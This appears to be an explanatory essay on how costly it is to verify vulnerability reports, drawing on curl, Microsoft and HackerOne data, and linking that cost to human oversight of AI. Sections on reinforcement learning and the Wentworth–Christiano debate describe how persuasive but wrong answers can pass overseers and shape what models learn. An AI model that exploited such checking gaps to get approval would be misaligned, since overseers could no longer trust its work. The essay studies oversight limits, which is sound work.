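# What bug bounty triage and exploit review show about the cost of verifying expert work

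## What is being verified, by whom, and why does the cost matter?

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for valid reports of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use to do harm. Triage is the work of deciding which reports are true and important enough for the software maker to act on. The people who do it usually did not look for the flaw themselves, often know little about the sender, and have limited time to judge a technical claim. Some of them work in public, which leaves a record of how much time and effort it takes to check expert work. That record is relevant to the newer problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose technical work they cannot redo themselves.

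### One report to curl

On 11 August 2025 Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities, reported a flaw in curl, a widely used open-source tool and library for transferring data. The curl project later published the details in *CVE-2025-9086* (2025). When a website marks a cookie as "secure", an unencrypted site should not be able to overwrite it. The flaw arose when a site set a secure cookie over an encrypted connection, then curl contacted the same hostname over an unencrypted one and received a cookie with the same name and the path "/". curl should have ignored the second cookie, but a mistake in the code that compares paths made it read past the end of a one-byte piece of memory. Depending on what came next in memory, curl could crash or let the unencrypted site replace the secure cookie.

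Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, described how the project handled such reports at the time in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Reports came in through HackerOne, a commercial platform, where only the reporter and curl's security team could read them. The team had seven experienced maintainers of the code, and on average one of them answered within the first hour. Assessing a report then took from hours to several days and usually involved several of the seven. Most reports described no security problem and were quickly closed, and the team moved ordinary bugs to the public bug tracker. If a report seemed to have merit, they asked follow-up questions, ran any code the reporter had supplied and discussed the results with the reporter.

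For the small fraction of reports that proved valid, the maintainers and the reporter worked out together what triggers the flaw and what it can lead to, and agreed on a severity of low, medium, high or critical. They also drafted a first patch at this stage, partly to test their own understanding. The team rated the cookie flaw low because an attacker would have to control the unencrypted site or intercept the traffic, and could neither control nor guess the contents of the memory being read. According to MITRE's *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), curl reserved an identifier for it on 16 August, which suggests the team had accepted the claim within five days.

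Most of the remaining time went on publication. curl's practice for low and medium flaws was to put the fix into the public code without mentioning security, so that it could be tested for some weeks before the next release. The team wrote an advisory, warned the distributors of open-source operating systems on 5 September, and published the advisory with the corrected version on 10 September. curl's machine-readable record, *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025), lists an award of 505 dollars. At the time, an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid people who reported curl flaws and based the amount on severity.

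Even a published verdict can need correcting. The curl advisory listed the affected versions as 7.31.0 to 8.15.0. The machine-readable record, which the project modified in May 2026, starts the range at 8.13.0 and covers only four releases. Identifying which old versions contain a flaw is also part of verification, and a range that is too wide leads people to patch software that was never at risk.

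curl would now handle a similar report more publicly. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that from 26 October, reports of low or medium severity belong in curl's public issue tracker, and only high and critical ones are handled privately. A maintainer first labels the issue as awaiting assessment, then as no vulnerability, low or medium. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) explained that anyone with a convincing objection can have the verdict reopened. He does not expect the work per report to shrink, but he hopes that more people will share it.

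### Reporters, triagers and maintainers

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability handling, distinguishes the finder of a flaw from the reporter, who notifies the vendor, though one person often does both. The vendor makes or maintains the software, and deployers have to install the patch. The reporter can also be a machine. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that on 5 November 2026 an Anthropic service sent curl one automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities.

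The triager is the first to judge a report. At curl the maintainers do this themselves, while many companies pay for help. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) describes how platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd match researchers to programmes, provide triage and manage disclosure. HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works* describes a paid service in which an AI system makes a first pass and can close some reports by itself. Human analysts question the reporter, write out the steps that reproduce the flaw, and suggest a severity and an award. The client's own staff then take over, and sometimes check the report again. According to GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, the software company's security staff usually trust the platform's verdict, but may repeat the validation if the impact could be wider than reported or they cannot otherwise settle the severity.

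Under a bounty, the vendor pays only the first person to submit a valid report of a given bug. Reporters are therefore not paid for time spent on searches that find nothing, and the vendor has to spend time reading whatever they send. Other organisations run disclosure programmes without payment. They publish a policy that tells researchers where to send reports and what they may test, and promises not to take legal action against those who follow the rules in good faith. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide by the US cybersecurity agency and partner agencies, notes that US federal civilian agencies and suppliers operating in the European Union must have such a policy. curl's programme is unpaid under its current policy.

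### The four judgements inside triage

A verdict on a report contains four judgements, and they call for different kinds of knowledge.

Someone has to establish whether the behaviour described in a report occurs. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* treats a report as an assertion that certain conditions let an adversary do something, and advises the recipient to replicate its main claims. The most helpful evidence is a proof of concept, which is an input or program meant to trigger the flaw when run. (An exploit goes further and achieves something an attacker would want.) A working proof of concept is a witness, meaning evidence that lets a checker confirm a claim without repeating the search. Running one still takes equipment and skill. CERT/CC tells vendors to give their analysts virtual machines, test networks and debuggers, and warns that some flaws depend on conditions that are hard to recreate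 in a test environment.

Software can misbehave without breaking a security promise. To decide whether it has broken one, the checker needs a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do and what the software must protect. curl's policy lists many kinds of misbehaviour that the project does not normally count as security problems, including small memory leaks, transfers that never end and most crashes that a malicious server can cause. The project reasons that such a server can already do comparable damage by stalling or sending enormous amounts of data, so a crash gives the attacker little extra. The list does not settle every case; for example, the maintainers acknowledge that people can disagree about what curl's documentation promises.

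*a CVE dispute* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) describes one such disagreement, which was entirely about this judgement. A reporter had found that curl could accept the wrong certificate for a web address whose hostname begins with a dot. The maintainers agreed that this was a bug and fixed it on 8 December 2025, but they declined to call it a vulnerability. The ordinary system of internet names does not allow such a hostname, so an attack would need a local change to the victim's machine or something equally unlikely, plus an impostor server with a matching certificate. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that adjudicates CVE disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June, then agreed with the maintainers on 24 June 2026, more than six months after the bug was fixed.

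The vendor must also find out whether it already knows of the flaw. This requires searching old reports and diagnosing the new one, since two reports with different symptoms can have the same cause. HackerOne's *Report States* allows a vendor to mark a report as a duplicate when a single fix resolves several submissions. If earlier reports are private, the reporter can't find out before submitting whether the vendor already knows of the flaw.

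Competent people disagree most visibly about severity. Curl's maintainers rated the cookie flaw that Big Sleep found as low, while Red Hat's *Bug 2394750 (CVE-2025-9086)* (2025) rated it medium. OSV's *CVE-2025-9086* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives it 7.5 out of 10, or high, under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The components of that score describe an easy remote attack that severely affects availability but not the confidentiality or integrity of data. Whoever assigned the score therefore counted the crash and left out the overwritten cookie. Curl's maintainers give crashes little weight, and they reject CVSS entirely. CERT/CC says scores help to rank reports against one another, but analysts should be free to override them.

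The confirmed rate is the share of submitted reports that the recipient accepts as vulnerabilities. A low rate does not mean that the remaining reports were all wrong. An unconfirmed report may describe a bug that does not exist, but it may also describe a real bug that is outside the threat model or that someone else reported first.

### What checking costs

Discovery means finding a flaw, a fix or a proof, and it includes failed searches. Verification, or checking, means deciding whether a submitted result is correct and matters. Repair is a separate job, although it can overlap with verification, as it does when the curl team drafts a patch to understand a flaw.

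Most obviously, checking takes experts' time away from other work. Stenberg noted on daniel.haxx.se that the attention to vulnerability reports before curl's June 2026 release had left the project with fewer new features than it wanted. Checking also costs money for triage services, test equipment and any bounties. Delay does harm too, because users stay exposed while a true report waits in a queue, and CISA and its partners point out that attackers may find the same flaw independently.

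Both false positives and false negatives do harm. A false positive is a wrong report that the recipient accepts or spends time reviewing before rejecting it. A false negative is a real flaw that the recipient dismisses or misses. CERT/CC advises analysts to presume that a report is credible and look for reasons to disqualify it, since "occasionally doing a bit of extra work on a bad report" is better than turning away a good one. That is sensible advice as long as bad reports are occasional. Stenberg worries about false positives at a later stage, when a vulnerability is published. By his estimate, the libcurl library has around thirty billion installations, and each published vulnerability makes work for security teams all over the world, so announcing a purely theoretical danger burdens many people outside the curl project.

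One measure brings much of this together. The checking cost per confirmed finding is the cost of reviewing all reports divided by the number confirmed. Let a valid report take *v* hours to review and an invalid one *w* hours, and let *p* be the confirmed rate. Each confirmed finding then costs

*v* + *w*(1 − *p*)/*p* hours.

Suppose a valid report takes eight hours to check and an invalid one takes one hour. If half of all reports are valid, reviewers spend an average of nine hours for each valid report they confirm. If one in twenty is valid, they spend 27 hours, even though no individual report is harder to judge.

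### Why AI oversight depends on this cost

People responsible for the technical work of an AI system are in much the same position as a triager. They must judge code, vulnerability reports or proofs that they did not produce and perhaps could not have produced. Proposals for human oversight often rest on the claim that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Even if it is, overseers have a fixed number of hours, so the time each check takes determines how much of the work they can examine properly. They can hold back the rest, let it through unexamined, or judge it by signs that are quicker to assess than the substance, such as a confident and well-organised write-up.

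The verdicts are also used to train AI models. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the graders are people, or programs built to imitate people's verdicts, their mistakes affect what the model learns. Accepting wrong but persuasive reports rewards persuasiveness, and rejecting correct findings because they were too laborious to follow discourages findings of that kind. Bounty hunters also learn from which reports earn money. But a mistaken payout mostly influences the person who receives it, whereas a consistent grading mistake over thousands of attempts can change how a model behaves on work that nobody checks.

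## Is checking an answer always easier than finding it?

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, gives the clearest support for the belief that checking an answer is easier than finding it. The wide gap it describes for many problems applies to claims that come with a witness, which is evidence that makes a claim quick to check. Triagers and overseers must also judge many claims that have no witness.

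### The argument from complexity theory

Theorists treat a problem as easy if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. These problems form the class P. Computer Things' *The Halting Problem is a terrible example of NP-Harder* (2025) defines the class NP as the yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has a witness that a computer can verify in polynomial time. NP includes every problem in P.

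One such problem is deciding whether some of the numbers in a set add up to zero. For example, the set might be −16, −7, −4, 3, 9 and 14. Without a witness, you may have to try all 63 combinations. If someone gives you the witness −16, −7, 9 and 14, you only need to check that those four numbers are in the set and that −16 − 7 + 9 + 14 = 0. Every extra number doubles the combinations, so a set of 60 has more than a billion billion, but a witness never contains more than 60 numbers.

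If we replace the 14 with a 10, no combination adds up to zero any more. No single subset can prove this, and the obvious way to be sure is to check all 63. NP requires a short witness only when the answer is "yes".

If P and NP were the same class, every problem whose answers can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that most computer scientists believe the classes differ, though nobody has proved it. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that they differ at 96% in late November.

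The size of the gap between checking and finding an answer is less certain than it seemed a few months ago. In October 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that solving a standard NP problem called 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm doesn't help find which of n numbers add up to zero, and the best methods for that still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps. The practical gap remains even for 3-SAT. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

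All of this concerns how the work grows as problems get larger, not how many hours an engineer will need for a bug report. Fortnow makes a related distinction in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), between the formal conjecture and the looser idea that people can efficiently compute whatever they can efficiently check. He thinks that AI and other advances already deliver most of the benefits people expected from P = NP. Finding answers can therefore become easy in practice, and the gap between finding and checking can narrow, even if P ≠ NP.

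### The halting-problem objection

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) objects to using NP as evidence that checking an answer is generally easier than finding it. He points out that NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so the argument shows only that checking is easier than finding where checking is easy to begin with.

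His counterexample is the halting problem. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning it finishes instead of running forever. The program can just print one word and stop. But no algorithm can check, for every possible program, whether it halts.

One commenter replied that the example changes the task. In the NP argument somebody else sets the problem and the searcher has to solve it, whereas in Wentworth's example the programmer may pick any program that is convenient. Another complained that the programmer has left out the witness. A claim that a program halts can have one: as Computer Things notes, the programmer can state the number of steps, and the checker can run the program for that long. (The number may be far too large for this to be practical, so the problem still isn't in NP.)

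A missing witness also explains a simpler example from the comments. Anyone can multiply two primes, but recognising that a large number is the product of exactly two primes seems to require factoring it. The factors 89 and 97 show that 8,633 is such a product, and whoever multiplied them to make the number knew them.

Another commenter observed that, in theory, checking an answer to a fixed problem never has to take more work than finding it, because the checker can ignore the witness and run the search again. This is little help to a triager who lacks the reporter's skill. It also doesn't help in judging a program that somebody else wrote, because writing your own safe program doesn't tell you whether theirs is safe.

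Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that people who delegate work can refuse any answer they cannot confirm. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and someone brings one that is barely taller than that. You would need very precise instruments to check it, but you can just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, you can reject a program you can't understand and ask for one that obviously halts.

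Wentworth answered that this works badly against an adversary, who looks for answers that fool the checker. A fooled checker has no reason to send the answer back. He also suspects that everyday experience makes checking look easier than it is, because people mostly outsource work that is easy to check. Bug bounties may be an example. Companies can buy vulnerability reports from strangers partly because a stranger can often demonstrate the flaw, so evidence from bounties probably makes checking technical work in general look easier than it is.

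Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about how good a check has to be. Wentworth argued that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers need not catch every problem. Christiano responded that nobody could write papers to an error-free standard either, and that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. How high that chance must be depends on the consequences of missing a wrong answer.

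Christiano and Wentworth disagreed less about software. Christiano agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. But he thought it quite easy to verify a correct claim that code has a security problem, and he expected AI systems to help overseers by pointing out such problems. He challenged Wentworth to produce a vulnerability that is really hard to confirm. Wentworth said that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common. Christiano replied that difficulty comes in degrees, so one can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise. If the reasoning is too hard to follow, the person who claims the flaw can also demonstrate it by attacking the system. Christiano had looked at some entries to a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code, and found that laypeople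 could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

Another commenter objected that an overseer who fixes one reported problem after another still has no reason to believe that the code does exactly what it should, which is what the overseer eventually wants to establish.

Wentworth is right that no general law makes checking easier than finding. Christiano is also right that an overseer can choose tasks with checkable answers and demand a witness. But rejecting answers still takes the checker's time, and some rejected answers are correct. A vendor that rejects every report it can't quickly confirm will reject some reports of real flaws. Christiano's remedy also doesn't help when the checker is confident but wrong.

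### "Easier" and "easy"

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, guesses that most of their disagreement about AI comes from Christiano's belief that verification is generally easy. If verification is easy, delegation should work in most areas, including AI safety research, which the alignment researcher Jan Leike has also proposed delegating to AI. Wentworth thinks verification is usually hard. He expects that if he researched his keyboard, water bottle or refrigerator in depth, he would find defects that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't notice these defects, manufacturers have little incentive to remove them. Likewise, he expects outsourced alignment work to turn out badly because the people who commission it don't know what to pay attention to.

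Critics replied that he had merged two claims, that checking is easier than finding and that checking is easy. Only the first compares the difficulty of checking with the difficulty of finding. A refrigerator with hidden defects is hard to check, but that doesn't mean the buyer could have built a better one more easily.

An overseer needs to know how long checking takes, both in hours and relative to finding. Suppose an expert needs 200 hours to find a flaw and 20 to confirm it. Delegating the search then saves a great deal of work, but a team with 40 hours a week can confirm only two flaws a week. If fifty arrive in a week, the team has to ignore most of them. If an AI system can find each flaw in an hour, checking takes twenty times as long as finding, even though the checkers' work hasn't changed.

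A narrower version of Wentworth's worry also holds after the correction. If a system's safety depends on a single property that nobody can check, easy checks on all its other properties don't help much.

### Claims that something exists and claims about all inputs

A single input that crashes a program proves that the program can crash. Proving that it never crashes means ruling out a crash on every possible input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all. To confirm the claim sooner, a checker needs an argument that covers all the inputs at once.

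Complexity theorists can state the extra difficulty precisely. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) considers programs meant to translate one problem into another. Verifying such a program requires showing that it preserves the right answer on every input of a given length. This adds another alternation between "there exists" and "for all" to the complexity of the problems themselves.

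Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every program. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved a version of it for tools that find or check true statements about programs. They also proved that finding and checking are equivalent problems when a tool has only finitely many statements to choose from. A tool that can check can then try each one in turn. The equivalence concerns only whether a tool can do the task, and trying every statement may still take far longer than checking one.

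A vulnerability report claims that a flaw exists, and a working proof of concept demonstrates the faulty behaviour. But some triage judgements cover all earlier reports or all possible attacks. To call a flaw new, the vendor has to be satisfied that no earlier report describes it. Demonstrating a damaging attack can show that a flaw is severe, but a low rating assumes that no attacker could do much worse. curl's low rating of the cookie flaw relied on this kind of assumption.

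Rejecting a report can be quick or nearly impossible, depending on what the triager means by rejection. If the reporter attributes the flaw to an overlong input and an earlier line of code already blocks such inputs, the triager can refute the claim by pointing to that line. Showing that there is no vulnerability anywhere near the place the reporter described is much harder. A proof of concept that fails on the triager's machine might still work on another attempt or under other conditions. So a rejection usually means that the reporter did not make the case, and a real flaw may remain.

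A single working input can confirm a bug report, but confirming the patch means showing that it stops every input that triggers the flaw and preserves everything the software should still do. Rerunning the old proof of concept is a useful test, but a patch that blocks only that input would pass. A single new input can prove that a patch is bad, but someone has to find that input first.

A claim about infinitely many cases can still be checked if it comes with a proof. A reader can confirm a theorem about every whole number, for example, by following a finite proof. Software seldom comes with a proof, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs of security properties for code in 123 open-source libraries. Each proof guarantees only the statement that was proved. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details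 Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these proofs cover particular entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a modelled computing environment.

### Unclear specifications and persuasive answers

A witness is of limited use if nobody has stated what it must show. Crashes are easy to check because almost everyone agrees that a program should not crash, and a tool can detect when it does. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with flaws that break the implicit rules of how software should work. These flaws rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A checker may reproduce the behaviour in a minute but then have to work out what the developers intended. curl's dispute over hostnames that begin with a dot was similar.

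Writing the specification down can take as much work as the task itself. Wentworth imagines receiving a large piece of C code from a contractor. He could in principle use formal verification to check that it does what he wants and has no security holes. But he argues in a comment under his 2024 post that stating what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code, assuming he understood his own wishes well enough. Choosing a refrigerator is harder still, because he couldn't write down what makes one best for him. One commenter objected that this isn't a computational problem, so complexity theory doesn't apply to it. That seems right, and it limits how far the NP argument can count for or against delegation.

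Checking also becomes harder when someone has selected the answers for looking right. Suppose a searcher generates 1,000 candidate reports, of which ten are correct. A quick inspection passes all ten and 2% of the wrong ones, or about twenty. If the searcher submits everything that passes, about two thirds of the submissions are wrong, even though the inspection catches 98% of errors. A reviewer who makes the same checks will accept them all.

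No one in this example has to be dishonest, and neither do Wentworth's manufacturers, who only need to spend money on qualities that buyers notice. An AI model that learns from reviewers' approval is under similar pressure. A check that doesn't depend on appearance, such as running the proof of concept, protects against this, but only for the part of the claim that the run tests.

### What the evidence should show

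If this account is right, several things should be visible in the records of people who check technical work.

- Reports with a working proof of concept should take less time to judge than reports without one. The saving should be greatest on whether the behaviour occurs, and smaller on severity and the threat model.
- Once somebody points out a real flaw, competent reviewers should usually be able to confirm it in much less time than an unaided search takes. If many true reports need weeks of expert work, or if experts often reject them, Christiano's view is in trouble.
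- Reviewers should do worse when they have to declare code free of flaws. Some patches should stop the original proof of concept and fail on a different input.
- Persuasive wrong reports should cost more to reject than crude ones, so better writing without better findings should raise the checking cost per confirmed finding.
- When finding becomes cheap, unchecked claims should pile up even if most of them are true. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) already reports over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

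## How much work does it take to judge one vulnerability report?

Estimates range from a few minutes to several days per report. Most are experienced people's recollections, and few are based on measured time. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends that anyone who announces vulnerabilities found with AI also publish the hours spent on validation and maintainer review, because a count of confirmed flaws doesn't show that work.

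### Hours and days at curl

In July 2025, each report to curl took three or four of the seven people on its security team between half an hour and three hours each, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). Many reports at the time were worthless and written by AI. In an interview with RedMonk, *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, he said one of those took "a couple of hours". Stenberg works on curl full-time and can absorb the lost time, but he wrote that some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for the project.

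*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for an October 2026 talk, gives "hours to days per issue" for understanding a report and deciding whether it describes a vulnerability. According to the slides, better reports take more time, and the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw.

One burst of reports allows a rough check on these figures. In a weekly email of 18 May 2026, Stenberg wrote that 18 reports had arrived within 24 hours the previous Thursday, and that the team had assessed most of them by Monday. At 12 hours each, all 18 would have taken 216 hours over four days, or nearly eight hours a day from each of seven people, several of whom work on curl only part of the time. Most of the reports probably took much less than 12 hours.

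Better reports take longer to judge because, when the behaviour is real, the maintainers still have to decide whether it breaks a security promise and how badly. They can stop as soon as they find that a report describes a function that doesn't exist. The reports are also long. Stenberg complains that every AI-written report now runs to hundreds of lines and often repeats itself.

In November 2026, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 reports with proofs of concept. The maintainers agreed that 41 described real problems, but they accepted only five as vulnerabilities and classed the other 36 as ordinary bugs. A working proof of concept may well save time in confirming that a problem occurs, but for most of these reports the harder question was whether the problem was a vulnerability. In one case, the proposed patch would have created the vulnerability that the report described.

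Even an experienced maintainer can change his mind about whether a bug is a vulnerability. In his weekly email of 18 April 2026, Stenberg mentions a report that he first confirmed as a vulnerability and then reclassified as "just a bug".

### Minutes for an alarm

Checkers spend much less time on alarms from static analysers, which are programs that look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. Developers interviewed for *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study of large-scale company software, needed about ten minutes to inspect one alarm. If the first developer judges an alarm false, a second reviewer inspects it in case the first overlooked a real bug. Dismissing an alarm therefore takes about twenty minutes, twice as long as accepting one. More than 90% of the alarms are false, so nearly all of them take the full twenty minutes.

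*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) is one of the few studies with measured times. Using session transcripts, the researchers found that participants took a median of 3.5 minutes from turning to a finding to stating their first verdict. But participants judged only 46% of findings correctly with one version of the researchers' tool and 53% with the other, and they were working in fifteen-minute blocks on findings they had not seen before. The median therefore measures how quickly people give a first verdict under time pressure, and a correct verdict may take much longer.

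Some estimates are assumptions. Stenberg's slides quote Contrast Security on an AI scan that cost 315 dollars and produced 3,560 findings. The company assumed each finding would take half an hour of an engineer's time, or 1,780 hours in total, and put the labour cost at 128,000 dollars. If each finding took ten minutes instead, the labour cost would fall by two thirds.

Calendar time is easier to find than hours worked, but it is a poor guide to effort. *SoK* (2026) examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes vulnerability reports on to vendors. The median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The initiative gives vendors 120 days, so the median may reflect the deadline more than the work. In 2026, Chrome's median time to fix was 36 to 45 days for outside reports and 16 to 26 days for those that named an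 AI system as the finder.

For *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review...*, Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024) asked 90 open-source maintainers to rate twelve difficulties of reviewing bounty reports. The time it takes came ninth. Reporters who care more about money or CVEs than about security came first, followed by pressure to review quickly. One maintainer worried that if he did not reply at once, the reporter might publish or exploit the flaw. Overstated severity and the difficulty of judging a flaw's practical impact also ranked above time. The researchers surveyed the maintainers in early 2024, before the recent surge in reports, so time might rank higher now.

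### Microsoft's queue

Microsoft has the largest queue with a stated time per report. Casey Ellis, founder of the bounty platform Bugcrowd, reports the figures in *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) from a talk he heard Joe Miller give at Offensive AI Con, an invitation-only conference held on 4–7 October (Help Net Security, *Offensive AI Con 2026*). Submissions had risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month, and an engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported issue did not exist. The share of reports with "nothing to fix" had peaked at 42% and since fallen to 24%.

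If 24% of the 10,000 reports Microsoft receives each month lead to no fix, that is 2,400 reports. At one hour each, they take 2,400 hours, or the full-time work of 15 engineers at 160 hours a month. This is a minimum, because Miller's figure of one hour was itself a minimum and the total leaves out the other 7,600 reports. If those also took an hour each, the whole queue would need more than 60 engineers.

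The falling share of reports with nothing to fix is a good sign for report quality, but it hasn't reduced the triage workload. At 1,000 reports a month, a tenth of today's volume, even the peak share of 42% would have meant only 420 such reports.

Microsoft's own accounts are less specific. *Strengthening secure software at global scale* describes handling "thousands of vulnerability reports" a year, from Microsoft's engineers and from outsiders, but gives no time per report. "Thousands" would be an odd way to describe 120,000 a year, so either most of the surge came later or Miller was counting something broader. In a post from May, Microsoft (2026) confirmed that volume had been climbing for several years and said the company was expanding its capacity to validate reports.

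eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* adds that Microsoft paid bounties on 2,531 reports in the year to June 2026, or about 210 a month. The periods don't match, but the gap between 210 and 7,600 is so wide that many reports probably contain something to fix and still don't earn a bounty. Someone has to sort those too.

### Why vendors reject reports

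Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 reports that 316 programmes on HackerOne had made public for *From Reviewers' Lens*. They used the vendor's final decision to label 8,542 reports valid and 1,400 invalid. They sorted the reasons for rejection only for reports of "information disclosure", in which software reveals something it should keep private. This was the most common type of flaw in the collection, with 931 reports.

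Their list has fifteen categories of reasons for rejecting a report. Some are obvious, such as spam, duplicates and problems that nobody could reproduce. Most of the others cover reports whose author had observed something real. The exposed data might be public anyway, or the password might be a placeholder used for testing. The software might be behaving as its designers intended, the fault might lie with another company's service, or the harm might be too small to act on. To reject a report on such grounds, a triager has to know what the vendor meant the software to do, which he can't learn just by reproducing the problem. The list does not show how common each reason is, and reports of other types of flaw may be rejected for other reasons.

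The collection does not show how often reports are wrong. Only 14% of its reports were invalid, but at curl, which contributed 180 reports to the collection, maintainers confirmed only about 15% of reports in the spring of 2026, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Reporters and vendors choose which reports to make public, and neither gains much from publishing a worthless one. The collection also contains no reports from private programmes. The rejected reports it does include may be unusually instructive or disputed.

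Zheng and colleagues also looked for signs that reviewers judge the reporter as well as the report. They found 259 pairs of nearly identical reports with different outcomes. In 155 pairs the reporter with the higher reputation on HackerOne got the better result, in 66 the reporter with the lower reputation did, and in the rest the two were equal. This is weak evidence that reviewers rely on reputation, though a reviewer who is short of time might well do so. HackerOne raises a reporter's reputation when a vendor accepts a report, so better results lead to higher reputation as well as the reverse. Some pairs also involve different vendors, and in one of these both decisions may have been right. Palo Alto Software accepted a report that its web page could be hidden inside another page to capture a visitor's clicks, while Kubernetes rejected the same complaint about its own website because a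 captured click there could not change anything sensitive.

### Why plausible but wrong reports cost the most

Worthless reports predate language models. Zheng and colleagues show a 2018 report, labelled critical, whose sender had reused a published demonstration. The vendor closed it as spam. In the first survey by Ayala and colleagues, 22 of 51 maintainers mentioned low-quality or spam reports as a difficulty.

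Ellis points out that obvious junk is quick to close. The time-consuming reports are those that look real but turn out to be nothing after a skilled person spends an hour checking them. Good presentation used to help triagers find the reports worth that hour. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) argues that well-written reports often reflected careful work, but that inexperienced or dishonest senders can now produce equally polished ones. Triagers therefore have to examine the substance of many more reports before rejecting them.

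A wrong report can also take longer to judge than a correct one. A triager testing a real flaw can stop as soon as it appears, but a failed attempt to trigger a flaw doesn't prove the report wrong. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025) describes a tool that tried to build exploits automatically for suspected flaws in packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers. In a test set of 119 reports that the tool could not confirm, 67 described exploitable flaws, so rejecting them all would have discarded more real vulnerabilities than false alarms.

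A claim that a flaw is new can be just as hard to disprove. Developers often fix security flaws without announcing them. The survey on AI slop warns that a language model can take such a fix and report the flaw as a new discovery, and there may be no public record that it was already fixed.

A report takes longest to disprove when its claim is vague or depends on unusual conditions, or when the reporter answers each objection with a slightly different claim.

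### When to stop checking

According to Ellis, Bugcrowd and many other companies designed their queues so that they would never dismiss a real vulnerability. He still thinks the principle is right, because a false positive wastes an hour, while a false negative leaves the bug in place and the researcher learns that reporting to the company isn't worth the effort. The next person to find the flaw may not report it.

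This suggests that a triager should keep checking as long as the chance that the report is real, multiplied by the loss from missing a real flaw, exceeds the cost of another hour of work. The rule assumes that an hour is enough to expose a real flaw. If it would do so only half the time, the hour is worth half as much.

In an example with invented numbers, an hour of a triager's time costs $100 and missing a real flaw costs $20,000. One in ten reports of this kind is real, and each hour of testing has a 50% chance of confirming a real flaw. The first hour is worth 10% × 50% × $20,000, or $1,000. Each hour without a result makes the report less likely to be real, which lowers the value of another hour.

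| Hours spent without a result | Chance that the report is real | Value of another hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $1,000 |
| 1 | 5.3% | $526 |
| 2 | 2.7% | $270 |
| 3 | 1.4% | $137 |
| 4 | 0.7% | $69 |

The triager should give up after four hours. A wrong report always takes the full four hours, while a real one takes just under two on average because the triager usually confirms it before the limit. In a batch of 100 such reports, the 90 wrong ones take 360 hours and the ten real ones take about 19. The triager still dismisses one real flaw in sixteen.

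How long a triager should spend on a report depends heavily on the starting chance that it is real. If a crude report has only a 0.5% chance, the first hour of checking is worth 50 dollars and the triager should close the report at once. If a report looks good enough to have a 30% chance, the triager should spend six hours on it before giving up. The size of the loss matters less. If a missed flaw costs 2 million dollars instead of 20,000, a hundredfold increase, the limit for the original report rises only from four hours to eleven. This assumes that every hour is equally informative. In practice the triager tries the easiest tests first, so later hours probably reveal less.

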